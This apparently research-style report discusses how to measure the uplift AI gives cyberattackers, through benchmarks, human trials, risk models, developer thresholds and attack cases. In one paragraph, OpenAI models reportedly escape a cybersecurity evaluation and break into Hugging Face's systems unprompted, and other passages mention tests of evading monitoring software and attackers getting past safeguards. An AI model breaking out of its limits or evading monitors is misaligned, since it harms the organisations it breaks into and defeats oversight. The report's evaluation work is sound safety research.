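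Scans of the internet can find some of this hidden activity. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the company Infrawatch tracked 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 host computers. The figure counts installations rather than attacks, and some may belong to legitimate security testers, for whom the frameworks were originally designed.

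Companies that report attacks may have reasons to exaggerate the role of AI. A security company can sell protection against the threat, and an AI developer can cite the attack to show that its model is powerful. A developer may also want to leave out attacks that make its safeguards look weak. Governments that were attacked may exaggerate AI's role too, because a breach by advanced AI may seem more excusable than one that exploited an old weakness. These motives don't show that a particular report is false, but they are a reason to look for independent evidence.

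Collecting more cases does not make up for the lack of a comparison group. Even Google's catalogue of over 12,000 attempted uses of AI in attacks cannot show by itself how the same people would have done without AI.

### When a case contradicts a test

A single case can still show that a conclusion drawn from a test is too broad. RAND's chatbot trial began in September 2025, the month Anthropic detected GTG-1002. GTG-1002 suggests that it would be wrong to infer from the failures on the trial's harder attack chains that the AI of 2025 was little help to skilled operators using an agent in a complete attack. It does not contradict the trial's results for novices with chatbots.

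The GTG-1002 campaign also shows how a benchmark score could overstate how much of an espionage campaign an agent can handle alone. A CTF checker rejects false flags automatically, but when the model in GTG-1002 invented a discovery, the operators had to find the mistake themselves. They could test a password by trying it, but judging whether stolen information was valuable took more effort. Newer models may invent less, so this caveat applies most directly to the AI of 2025.

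Records of real attacks can also understate what AI can do, because attackers have little reason to use harder methods while easy ones work. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that campaigns so far have exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched systems, and conclude that AI does not yet get attackers into systems with sound basic security. But agents devised new techniques in AISI's later Zero Energy test, so the absence of sophisticated AI attacks from the records is weak evidence that models cannot carry them out.

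### Could a shared database measure uplift?

Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers and teams that track attackers build a "widely accessible database" of correlations between AI misuse and malicious cyber activity. Each side has information the other lacks. Developers can see what users asked a model to do, including requests that led nowhere, while the teams tracking attackers can see what happened to victims and also know about attacks that didn't involve AI. Linking these records could show which uses of AI tend to lead to real intrusions.

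However, a correlation would not be an estimate of uplift. In the invented example below, attackers with AI succeed twice as often overall only because a larger share of their targets are weakly protected. AI does not improve their chances against either weakly or well protected targets.

| Target | Successes with AI | Successes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly protected | 96 of 800 (12%) | 36 of 300 (12%) |
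| Well protected | 4 of 200 (2%) | 14 of 700 (2%) |
| All | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |

The database would therefore need to record how well each target was protected and whether the attackers or the AI found it. If the attackers chose the targets themselves, as in GTG-1002, it is fairer to compare targets with similar protection. But if the AI found the weakly protected targets, that was part of its help, and the same comparison would hide it.

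To support even a rough estimate of uplift, the database would need at least the following:

- failed attempts as well as successes, both with and without AI;
- the evidence that an attacker did or did not use AI, and how strong it is;
- the model and scaffold, whether the safeguards were working, and what the AI did in each phase;
- the attacker's skill and resources before getting help from AI;
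- the hours people spent on the attack, and the damage it caused.

The attacker's skill would be especially hard to record. Anthropic says that the sophistication of an attack is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. If investigators judged skill from the attack itself, they could mistake a novice with a good AI agent for an expert, and the database would not show how much the AI had helped. They would need other evidence, such as the attacker's earlier work or questions to the model.

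Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, suggests describing attackers by six characteristics: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and available time. The scheme is meant for planning pre-release tests of a model. If the database used the same categories, researchers could check how closely the participants in a trial resemble real attackers.

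A public database of attacks might also show attackers which behaviour gets them caught, and victims may not want to share details of their defences. Publishing a summary and restricting access to the full records would reduce both problems but make the results harder for outsiders to check. Neither version would include much about models that attackers run privately.

Even in good records, attackers who choose AI would still differ from those who don't. Sudden changes in access could help researchers separate those differences from the effect of AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models worldwide in June 2026 after a US export order. If a database had covered the weeks before and after, researchers could have checked whether attackers who relied on those models became less successful than attackers who did not. Because the first group could have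 switched to other models, the comparison would have measured the advantage of the withdrawn models over the next best ones, not the full uplift from AI.

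## How are test results turned into estimates of risk?

Anyone deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much extra damage attackers could do with it. Benchmark scores and trial results don't measure that damage, so researchers have tried two ways of linking them to it. A team at Google DeepMind started with real attacks and worked out which tests would matter most. Murray and colleagues, many of them at SaferAI, started with benchmark scores and estimated the damage that might follow.

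### Tests aimed at the costliest phases

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare their method to the way economists measure inflation, by tracking the price of a representative basket of goods. Their basket contains typical cyberattacks, and the price is what an attacker must spend in time, effort and expertise. The method has four stages:

1. **Choose typical attacks.** The researchers studied more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with databases of past incidents and the opinions of security experts. They chose attacks that are common, do serious harm and seem likely to benefit from AI. They report seven types but describe only six: phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, attacking a website's database, and exploiting vulnerabilities that the software's maker doesn't know about. Murray and colleagues, who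 reused the list, include a seventh, which attacks a website's visitors through the site.
2. **Find the bottlenecks.** For each type, the researchers asked which phases are slowest, need the most labour or expertise, or are hardest to repeat against many targets. They then considered where AI could reduce those costs. Finding an unknown vulnerability is a bottleneck, for example, because it can take specialists months.
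3. **Write tests for those phases.** With outside organisations, they created 50 new challenges in capture-the-flag format. Some require the model to avoid detection by monitoring software, a skill that the researchers say other tests often overlook.
4. **Run the tests and combine the results.** The intended output is a score for how much cheaper a model makes the attacks in the basket.

An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of the 50 challenges, including eight of the ten easiest and four of the 28 rated medium. According to the paper's text, it solved none of the 12 rated hard, although a table lists one of them with a 10 per cent success rate. The model solved 40 per cent of the challenges in operational security, which includes avoiding detection, but only about 6 per cent of those in exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could neither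 carry out a complete attack nor significantly assist a high-impact one. The model dates from early 2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared.

The difference between phases may partly reflect how the researchers built the challenges. They note that the operational security challenges usually didn't require a long series of exact commands, and this model often made small mistakes in commands.

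The fourth stage is the least developed. The published results are mostly success rates, which don't show how much time or money an AI saves a person. The 12,000 records can't show this either, and they may also miss future uses, since few attackers ask a model for help they don't expect it can give.

### Why does the weakest phase matter most?

The reason for concentrating on bottlenecks is easiest to see with probabilities. Consider an invented attack with five phases, all of which must succeed. The chance of completing it is

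0.95 × 0.60 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.90 ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 per cent.

The last column of the table gives the chance of completing the attack if AI made one phase certain to succeed and changed nothing else.

| Phase | Chance of success without AI | Chance of completing the attack if this phase were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | 95% | 2.7% |
| Get into the network | 60% | 4.3% |
| Gain control of a machine | 10% | 25.7% |
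| Reach other machines | 50% | 5.1% |
| Take the data | 90% | 2.9% |

Perfecting the third phase makes the attack ten times as likely to succeed, while perfecting the first barely changes its chance of success. An AI that perfected the other four phases but gave no help with the third would raise that chance to only 10 per cent.

In general, raising a phase's chance of success from p to p′ multiplies the whole attack's chance of success by p′/p. Since p′ cannot exceed 1, the largest possible multiplier is 1/p, which is close to 1 for a phase that already usually succeeds.

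The weakest phase has the most room for improvement, but AI may not improve it much. Raising the third phase from 10 to 12 per cent multiplies the total by 1.2, whereas raising the fourth from 50 to 75 per cent multiplies it by 1.5. The method therefore needs tests of each phase as well as a list of bottlenecks. Researchers also have to repeat the analysis as models improve, because the bottleneck can move. If AI raised the third phase to 70 per cent, for example, the fourth would become the weakest.

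### From a benchmark score to expected damage

Murray and colleagues used this kind of chain in a calculation that also includes the number of attackers, how often they attack and the damage from each successful attack. They built one risk model for each of nine scenarios, which range from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to a state stealing weapons designs.

Each risk model begins with a baseline, an estimate of the yearly damage if attackers got no significant help from AI. The researchers took the figures from police and government reports, security companies and past cases, and an expert reviewed each model. They took the phases of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 groups, and estimated the chance of success in each relevant phase, assuming the previous phase had succeeded.

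Next, nine cybersecurity experts considered a series of hypothetical AI systems, each able to solve a particular *Cybench* or *BountyBench* task and every easier task. For each system, the experts estimated how it would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the success of each phase and the damage. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Then they discussed their reasons in a workshop and revised their answers.

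Each expert had to make about 50 estimates for a single scenario, so the researchers used human experts for only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered in the role of five different experts.

Finally, a computer simulation combines the estimates. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. Repeating this many times produces a range of possible losses.

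Drawing all the values from one expert at a time can raise the average estimate. Suppose one expert thinks AI would double all four factors and another thinks it would change nothing. The first implies 16 times the damage (2 × 2 × 2 × 2) and the second implies no increase, so the average is 8.5 times. Averaging the experts' answers for each factor first would give 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about five times. The simulation's results show how much the experts disagree, but one alarmed expert can greatly raise the average.

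### Ransomware attacks on small firms

The human experts assessed a scenario in which criminal groups of about ten people break into small and medium-sized firms through a vulnerable web application. The groups steal each firm's data, encrypt its systems and demand payment, aiming for about $100,000 on average.

Nobody has a list of such groups, so Murray and colleagues estimated their number. They began with about 700 groups and individuals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others. They assumed that around 200 of these were ten-person groups, that 40 per cent of the ten-person groups attacked firms of the right size, and that 40 per cent of the groups attacking such firms both stole and encrypted data. They then multiplied the result by 29 per cent, the approximate share of attacks that begin with a software vulnerability, which left roughly ten groups.

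| Baseline factor | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group each year | 75 | 200 | 500 |

The most likely figures give 2,000 attempts a year, so each extra percentage point in the success rate would mean 20 more successful attacks, or about $2 million in ransoms, not counting the victims' other costs. But the number of groups alone could range from a tenth of the central estimate to four times that estimate, even before considering AI.

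The experts gave reasons why AI might not increase every factor. Besides writing code, a new ransomware group may have to pay its supplier a deposit, and it must make victims believe its threats. AI could save a group time on technical work, but the group might still avoid launching many more attacks for fear of attracting the police. The experts were especially divided over ransom negotiations, and some doubted that a model's skill at hacking tasks predicted its skill at persuading a company to pay.

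The human experts still expected AI to raise the total risk, and by much more than Claude did when playing the role of an expert. The two sets of estimates could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human average was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, so a minority of very high estimates had a large effect on it.

The AI of autumn 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. Claude attributed the reductions to the possibility that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Claude also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the most damaging outcomes and lowered the average, so the method may partly explain the two reductions. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

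### Where does judgement replace measurement?

The crucial judgement is how a benchmark score relates to a change in attackers' behaviour. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect the two, so an expert who knows exactly which tasks a model solved must still guess how many more firms a criminal group would break into with the model's help.

The researchers use judgement even earlier, when they convert a score into a level of ability. The best agent on *BountyBench* had found the vulnerability in five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 from easiest to hardest. The researchers added these ranks to get 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, so they treated the agent as if it had solved those 14 and nothing harder. This made the estimates manageable, but it replaced an agent that had a few successes on hard tasks with one that reliably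 solved easy tasks, and the two might be useful to very different attackers.

The link can also fail when a benchmark becomes too easy. Murray and colleagues wanted benchmarks with room for improvement, but *Cybench* no longer has any for the leading models. Two models with perfect scores now get the same estimate from that part of the calculation, even if one is much more useful to a criminal.

Trial data could replace the experts' guesses for some of the factors. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety research should focus on measuring uplift in people's ability to cause harm. Such measurements would be close to what the risk models need for each phase of an attack.

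Because Murray and colleagues express each probability as a beta distribution, there is a standard way to add trial results. Suppose an expert thinks that a group with AI has a 30 per cent chance of passing a certain phase, and is about as confident as someone who has seen three successes in ten attempts. In a trial, 20 of 40 participants with AI then pass it. The combined estimate is

(3 + 20) / (10 + 40) = 23/50, or 46 per cent.

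With 400 participants and the same success rate, the estimate would be just under 50 per cent, and the expert's original guess would hardly affect it. Researchers could use the control group in the same way to check the baseline.

This works only if the participants resemble the attackers in the scenario. The volunteers in RAND's trial (Aguirre and colleagues) are a poor substitute for ten professional criminals with about $1 million to spend. Murray and colleagues consider a realistic trial impossible for the most capable states.

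The time limit matters too. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which uses a biological threat as its example, treats the chance of success as something that depends on how long a person keeps trying. If f(t) describes how attackers' time is distributed and p(t) is the chance of success after time t, the overall success rate is

∫ f(t) p(t) dt.

The integral is an average over amounts of time, weighted by how many attackers spend each amount. The table gives an invented example with only three amounts of time.

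| Time invested | Share of attackers | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 60% | 0% | 1% |
| One week | 30% | 2% | 8% |
| One month | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| **All attackers** | **100%** | **2.6%** | **6.0%** |

A trial with eight-hour sessions, like RAND's, could fill in only the first row, where uplift is one percentage point. Uplift across all attackers is 3.4 points, and most of that comes from people who try for longer.

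The safety case also compares an AI system before and after its developer adds safeguards, using tests of how much effort people need to get harmful requests answered. Murray and colleagues instead assume that attackers have full access to the model's abilities, which could make their estimates too high for a well-protected model. They point out, however, that determined attackers can still get past many safeguards.

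Trials would help least in estimating the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, and the experts disagreed much more about these than about the chances of success. A trial could show how much time AI saves, which gives some idea of how many more attacks a group could attempt, but it cannot show how many people would take up crime.

Benchmarks also have one advantage over trials, because experts can consider a score no model has reached yet, while a trial measures only existing systems. A risk model built on RAND's chatbot trial would already need revising to account for Sperisen and colleagues' agent results.

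### Updating the estimate as evidence arrives

Developers often state in advance what level of risk would require stronger protections. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the thresholds that AI companies had published and found that many depended only on capabilities or narrow scenarios and had little connection to evidence of harm. Even Meta's framework, which begins with outcomes such as the automated takeover of a well-protected company network, listed success at complex CTF challenges as the ability that would make such a takeover possible.

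Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using Bayesian networks to connect such abilities to harm. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows link related variables, and each variable's probability depends on the variables that point to it. One arrow might run from a model's skill at writing personalised messages to the share of people who fall for them. The probabilities can come from benchmarks, trials, crime reports or expert opinion, and analysts can revise them as new evidence arrives.

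To take an invented case, analysts think there is a 30 per cent chance that criminals in a certain country have widely adopted AI for phishing. They expect yearly losses of $10 million if so and $4 million if not, which gives an average of $5.8 million. Reported losses then rise. The analysts had thought a rise 80 per cent likely with widespread adoption and 40 per cent likely without it, so the probability of adoption becomes

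(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.40) ≈ 0.46.

The expected loss rises to about $6.8 million. If a regulator had set a threshold of $6.5 million, the new evidence would have pushed the estimate past it, even though no model's benchmark score had changed.

Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks, but a simpler kind that runs in one direction, from benchmark scores to damage. They say their network cannot answer some questions, such as how success in one phase changes the chance of success in another. They give figures for nine scenarios. Jackson and colleagues focus on the method and illustrate it with phishing, without proposing a definitive threshold.

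The Berkeley approach makes it easier to combine different kinds of evidence, but it still requires judgement. In the phishing example, the analysts chose the 80 and 40 per cent figures themselves. If they had thought a rise in losses equally likely with and without widespread use of AI, the same crime report would not have changed their estimate.

### What can a simulated novice stand for?

Because trials are slow and expensive, researchers may want to replace the participants with software that sends a model the requests a novice might make. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues used a benchmark of this general kind and also ran a study with people. A script kiddie is an attacker with little skill who relies on tools written by others. The benchmark has eight offensive tasks that such a person might realistically attempt, and experts checked that the steps in each were feasible.

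The researchers tested ten models from four families. The models rarely refused to help, and most produced complete, working code. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini wrote the code closest to ready for use.

A simulated novice is a reasonable substitute for a real one when testing whether a model refuses a request and whether its answer would work, and researchers can easily put identical requests to every new model. But the simulated novice follows a plan that experts have already checked. A real novice might not know what to ask for next, might run good code in the wrong place, or might give up after the first error.

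Repeating the simulation doesn't solve this problem. A thousand runs could measure very precisely how often a model gives a useful answer, but they wouldn't show how many people could use that answer. Simulated people may also be too alike. Claude's simulated experts in the study by Murray and colleagues disagreed with each other less than the human experts did, and a set of simulated novices could likewise leave out the most and least capable people.

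In the human study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at the eight tasks, either with code written by AI or with only the internet. Those with the code completed an average of 0.88 more steps (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and did better on seven of the eight tasks. This suggests that the code helped real novices, but less than one extra step is far from a complete attack unless the task is short or the person is nearly finished.

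A second analysis, which combined separate results for each task, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59 per cent chance that a randomly chosen participant with the code would do better than one without it, with a confidence interval of 46 to 72 per cent. A 50 per cent chance would mean no benefit. Che and colleagues think eight tasks were probably too few for a clear answer.

The researchers also report that weaker participants gained most. Among people who worked under both conditions, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 per cent of the gap to the top performers. Part of this gain may not be real. If they identified weak performers by their results without the code, some of those people had had a bad day and would probably have done better on the next task anyway.

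### Counting AI's help to defenders

All these methods focus on what attackers gain. An estimate of the net change in risk must also include what defenders gain, because a model that finds a vulnerability can help a criminal exploit it or help the software's maker repair it. Rodriguez and colleagues mention a competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, in which teams built autonomous systems that could find, exploit and fix vulnerabilities in real open-source software.

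The ransomware scenario shows how much this could matter. If 2 per cent of its 2,000 attempts a year succeed, there are 40 successful attacks. If AI doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3 per cent, there are 120. The table adds AI for defenders, with invented figures for the share of those attacks that it would stop.

| Share of the 120 attacks that defenders' AI stops | Successful attacks | Change from the original 40 |
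|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | +80 |
| Half | 60 | +20 |
| Two-thirds | 40 | 0 |
| Three-quarters | 30 | −10 |

Attackers get the same help in every row, yet the overall risk could triple or fall by a quarter. Even a perfect measurement of attackers' uplift would not be enough to predict which of these outcomes would occur.

Murray and colleagues left new defences out of their first models because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders will. The pace of ordinary software repairs gives some support for this. They cite a 2023 report by British authorities, which found that criminals often had a way to exploit a vulnerability within a week of the repair being released, while about 10 per cent of devices could remain unrepaired after four months. AI that writes repairs more quickly would do little for a firm that doesn't install them. This suggests that defenders' gains will arrive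 late and unevenly, but it doesn't justify permanently setting those gains to zero in the models.

Benchmarks provide some evidence about defence. *BountyBench* also scores repairs of vulnerabilities, but Murray and colleagues used only its results for finding them. Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether a model could avoid monitoring software, and suggest using their framework to measure how much a defence raises an attacker's costs. Neither the repair scores nor the monitoring test shows how well a company's staff would use AI to protect a network.

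The trials with human participants provide even less evidence about defence, because only the people playing the attacker were given AI. Jackson and colleagues do discuss AI countermeasures in their phishing study, and a Bayesian network can include them as another variable. For most kinds of attack, though, the probabilities for that variable would again have to come from expert opinion.

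## How could a testing programme use both methods?

A developer can run a benchmark on a new model within days. A trial takes months, but it shows how much the model helps people. A testing programme could therefore run benchmarks at every release and hold occasional trials to check how the scores relate to the help human attackers get. Developers' rules already refer to uplift, although much of the evidence developers cite on cyberattacks comes from tests without a control group.

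### What do developers' thresholds say?

A safety framework is a document in which a developer states what level of capability would call for stronger protections. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member of the Forum, an industry body, has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. It also acknowledges that setting and evaluating these capability thresholds can be difficult.

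Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its cyber threshold in terms of uplift. A model reaches the threshold if it "provides sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm on a severe scale. The baseline for uplift is a world without generative AI. To find out whether a model is close to the threshold, Google runs "early warning evaluations", which can include automated benchmarks, and may also consult experts. The framework does not require a trial with people before Google decides whether a model has reached the threshold. Google has therefore set a threshold for HA − H, the improvement in people's success rate, but may judge it partly from A, the success rate of the AI alone.

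OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" as a risk of cyber offence, which concerns uplift for people with little skill. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. These rules may change. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the document.

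The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no cyber threshold. Two of its four thresholds concern different levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, and the other two concern automated research and AI systems that might sabotage their operators. Anthropic deals with cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which sorts models' capabilities into tiers.

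It is hard to say how many developers have run an uplift trial on hacking, because some may not have published theirs. Meta published one in 2024. Paskov and colleagues interviewed researchers about 16 uplift studies in various fields, and the researchers did not expect to publish three of them, for commercial or security reasons.

### Would a trial have helped with GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026. The company's earlier warnings had also relied on capability tests. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI cited a capture-the-flag exercise on which GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November.

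OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, which was too little time for any uplift trial to produce a result.

A trial would also have been the wrong test for OpenAI's decision about how to protect Astra during development, because a model can do damage at that stage without any human attacker. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it. This danger depends on the AI's own ability and whether it stays within its limits.

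Uplift matters more for deciding who should have access to a model and with which safeguards. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical. Mehraj's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla classified as high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

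These numbers show what specialists achieved with the model, but there was no comparison group. The vulnerabilities included 588 that were previously unknown, which suggests those were hard to find without AI, though perhaps nobody had searched for them with the same effort. A trial could give similar specialists the same code and number of hours, with some using GPT-6 Cyber and others using its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI had rated only High. The difference in their results would show how much the new model adds for experts.

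### Four groups on the same tasks

The gaps in earlier studies suggest an experiment in which four groups attempt the same tasks:

- people with ordinary tools and web search, whose success rate is H;
- people who also have a chatbot, whose success rate is C;
- people who have an agent instead of the chatbot, whose success rate is G;
- the agent alone, whose success rate is A.

Researchers would randomly assign people to the first three groups and run the agent many times for the fourth. The chatbot and the agent would use the same model version and safeguards. C and G are both types of HA, but keeping them separate shows how much the form of the AI matters.

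| Comparison | Question it answers | Confusion it removes |
|---|---|---|
| C − H | How much does advice from a chatbot help? | In NeuroGrid, teams chose whether to use AI, so skill and AI help were mixed |
| G − H | How much does an agent help? | RAND's researchers ran the agents themselves, so novices' results with them are unknown |
| G − C | How much does it matter that the AI can act? | RAND changed the model and the format at the same time |
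| A − G | How much success do people lose by using the agent badly? | The Shanghai report treated the AI's own score as a measure of uplift |

Suppose that H is 10 per cent, C is 20 per cent, G is 55 per cent and A is 80 per cent. The chatbot gives an uplift of 10 points and the agent an uplift of 45. Someone who had only the benchmark result and the control group would have expected the agent to give an uplift of at least 70 points (80 − 10). The missing 25 points are what people lose by failing to get the agent working, instructing it badly or interrupting it. A better product might recover some of those points without changing the model. If G were higher than A, people would be adding something the agent lacks, as the specialists did after the university contest.

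The experiment also gives an estimate of q, the share of people who can successfully hand a task to the agent. If those who cannot do so succeed as often as people without AI, then

q = (G − H) / (A − H) = 0.45 / 0.70 ≈ 0.64.

RAND's conclusion about novices with agents depends on this number. The estimate would be too high if the agent also gave useful advice to people who never managed to hand over the whole task.

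The number of participants depends on which comparison matters most. By the usual formula, with 80 per cent power, researchers would need about 196 people per group to detect the chatbot's 10-point uplift and about 13 to detect the agent's 45-point uplift, although the formula is rough for groups that small. With 50 people in each of the three human groups, a total close to that of RAND's trial, they could reliably detect an uplift of 22 points or more from a starting rate of 10 per cent. They would need more people to compare novices with experts. The fourth group would cost less than the others because it has no human participants.

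The agent working alone must have a fair chance. A person can restart a stuck agent, so the unaided agent should also be allowed to restart until time runs out. Someone who has never seen the solutions should write the unaided agent's prompt. The researchers should also check the records of all four groups for flags obtained without an attack.

### Trials every six months

The four-group experiment would still be too slow to repeat for each new model. In February 2026, METR published a personal view by one of the researchers behind Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial in biology. The post proposes in-depth trials about twice a year, and more often later, alongside the benchmarks that developers run for each release. The trials would show whether the benchmarks are a good guide.

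The proposal addresses a mismatch in timing. A company typically has a few days to a few weeks between the end of a model's training and its planned release, but a rigorous trial can take many weeks. Four new leading models appeared while the laboratory trial was running. Low benchmark scores helped to rule out a risk until AI systems began to beat experts on most biology benchmarks. The leading models now have perfect scores on *Cybench*, so it can no longer help to rule out a hacking risk for them either.

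To check a benchmark, researchers could use its scores to predict the uplift from several models, publish the predictions and then run the trial. The laboratory researchers also collected forecasts in advance, and their result surprised most of the experts. If people gained much less than predicted, the four-group design would show whether the agent did badly on the trial's tasks or people used it badly.

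Between trials, developers could run each new model alone on the trial's tasks, provided the tasks stay secret. Suppose a new agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time, up from 80 in the example above. If people hand tasks over to it as well as before, the new uplift is about 0.64 × (0.95 − 0.10), or 55 points. If everyone can now hand them over, it is 85 points. The benchmark result narrows the likely uplift to a range, and a new trial would be most valuable when a decision depends on where in that range the uplift falls.

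Google's framework sets "alert thresholds", which flag that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. A testing programme could use a similar rule to start an extra trial when a new agent's score rises sharply.

### How much would the trials cost?

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, according to the METR post. That is almost five times the estimated $0.4 million for one biology benchmark, VCT, but less than the estimated $2.9 million for another, LAB-Bench. The post argues from this comparison that cost is less of a barrier than people assume. Two such trials a year would still cost $3.8 million, though later ones could reuse much of the preparation.

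Benchmarks have an advantage because developers can rerun them on new models. But according to the post, if models "beat" most benchmarks within months, developers have to keep paying for new ones, which brings the yearly costs of benchmarks and trials closer together. The post also notes that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is easy once participants are available. That is true of recruitment and administration, but each model still needs enough users. If 150 people were divided evenly between a control group and three models, each group would have only about 38.

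According to the post, staffing is a greater obstacle than money. Four people spent more than a year of dedicated work setting up the laboratory trial, including pilot tests and ethics approval. Later trials should be quicker, according to the post. A hacking trial might also be cheaper, because it needs no laboratory and RAND's participants had eight hours instead of eight weeks. But someone has to build and maintain realistic targets, and AISI took five months to build Zero Energy.

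### Can trials keep up with cyber models?

The proposal depends on the developer being able to meaningfully reverse a release decision. If a trial shows that a closed model is riskier than expected, the developer can tighten its safeguards. According to the METR post, a somewhat higher risk for a few months may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely, but this argument fails if nobody can undo the release, if the possible harm before the next trial is too great or if the wait is too long.

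Open-weight models do not meet the first condition, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. For these models, a trial would have to come before the release and include a version without safeguards. Under its framework, Google could release the weights of a model that has reached a critical level if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Trial results would be especially valuable for that decision because Google could not reverse the release.

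Trials of closed models could also help forecast the effects of open ones. Open models are only four to six months behind, so the results would have to come out within about four months to give a warning in time. RAND's results appeared more than eight months after its trial began, and a trial that slow would report after the comparable open model was released.

Rapid progress in models' cyber abilities makes the wait harder to accept, even for closed models. If AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months holds, the length of task that models can complete grows by a factor of about 2.4 in six months, and about 3.5 in the eight and a half months between the start of RAND's trial and its publication. Attackers were already using AI agents in 2026, so a developer cannot easily argue that misuse in the meantime is unlikely.

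The METR post mentions a possible solution, a "continuous" trial in which researchers keep recruiting people and observe them as new models appear. This would suit hacking because people can take part from home. Researchers would avoid the delay of setting up each trial, but a new model would still start with no participants. If 30 recruits a month were divided equally among the three human groups, each group would take five months to reach 50 people. Researchers could save time by reusing recent control participants, as long as the tasks and the ordinary tools had not changed.

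A developer also needs to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed. The METR post notes that some recent filters for chemical and biological requests probably took months to develop, and advises companies to decide in advance which results would make them switch safeguards on. For example, a company could commit to switching them on if the top of the plausible range for novices' uplift reaches 15 percentage points. Using the top of the range would prevent a small, imprecise trial from being treated as proof of safety.

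### What would make the trials comparable?

A programme is useful only if results can be compared across its trials. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed ways to make this easier, several of which require organisations to cooperate.

One proposal is for a group of organisations to build a shared library of tasks and split the cost. Before using a task, researchers could ask experts and decision-makers how well it represents the danger they care about. Aguirre and colleagues similarly recommend standardising measures of uplift for cyberattacks and concentrating on bottlenecks, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. A library of hacking tasks would have to be private, so that models and participants could not find the solutions. Organisers would also have to replace tasks regularly, while keeping some old ones so that they could compare results across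 trials.

Agreed control conditions would make it clear what each uplift figure is measured against. Paskov and colleagues distinguish the control group in a single study from the baseline, the fixed reference point for comparing studies over time. Without a fixed baseline, a large increase in uplift can look harmless because it happens in small steps. If six trials each compare a new model with the previous one and find an uplift of 5 points, no single result seems alarming, but the total is 30 points. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem.

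Google's framework calls for two control groups. One would have no AI, because the framework's threshold requires that comparison. The other would have the best public model, because Google may consider what public models can do when it judges the remaining risk of a release.

To keep AI out of a control group, researchers can issue laptops that block AI sites or schedule the groups at different times. After the study, they can let participants admit to breaking the rules without penalty, then estimate how much the cheating affected the result. Dropping the people who cheated could create a new bias if they were the ones who found the task hardest.

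To keep comparisons stable, developers would guarantee that a model stays the same throughout a study and give researchers access to the saved version later. Researchers could then test a 2026 model again in 2027 with new participants. If these participants do better with it than similar people did in 2026, and the control group has not improved, people have probably become better at using AI. This would help to separate how well people use AI now from how well they will use it after a few years of practice, two questions that one interviewee said researchers often confuse.

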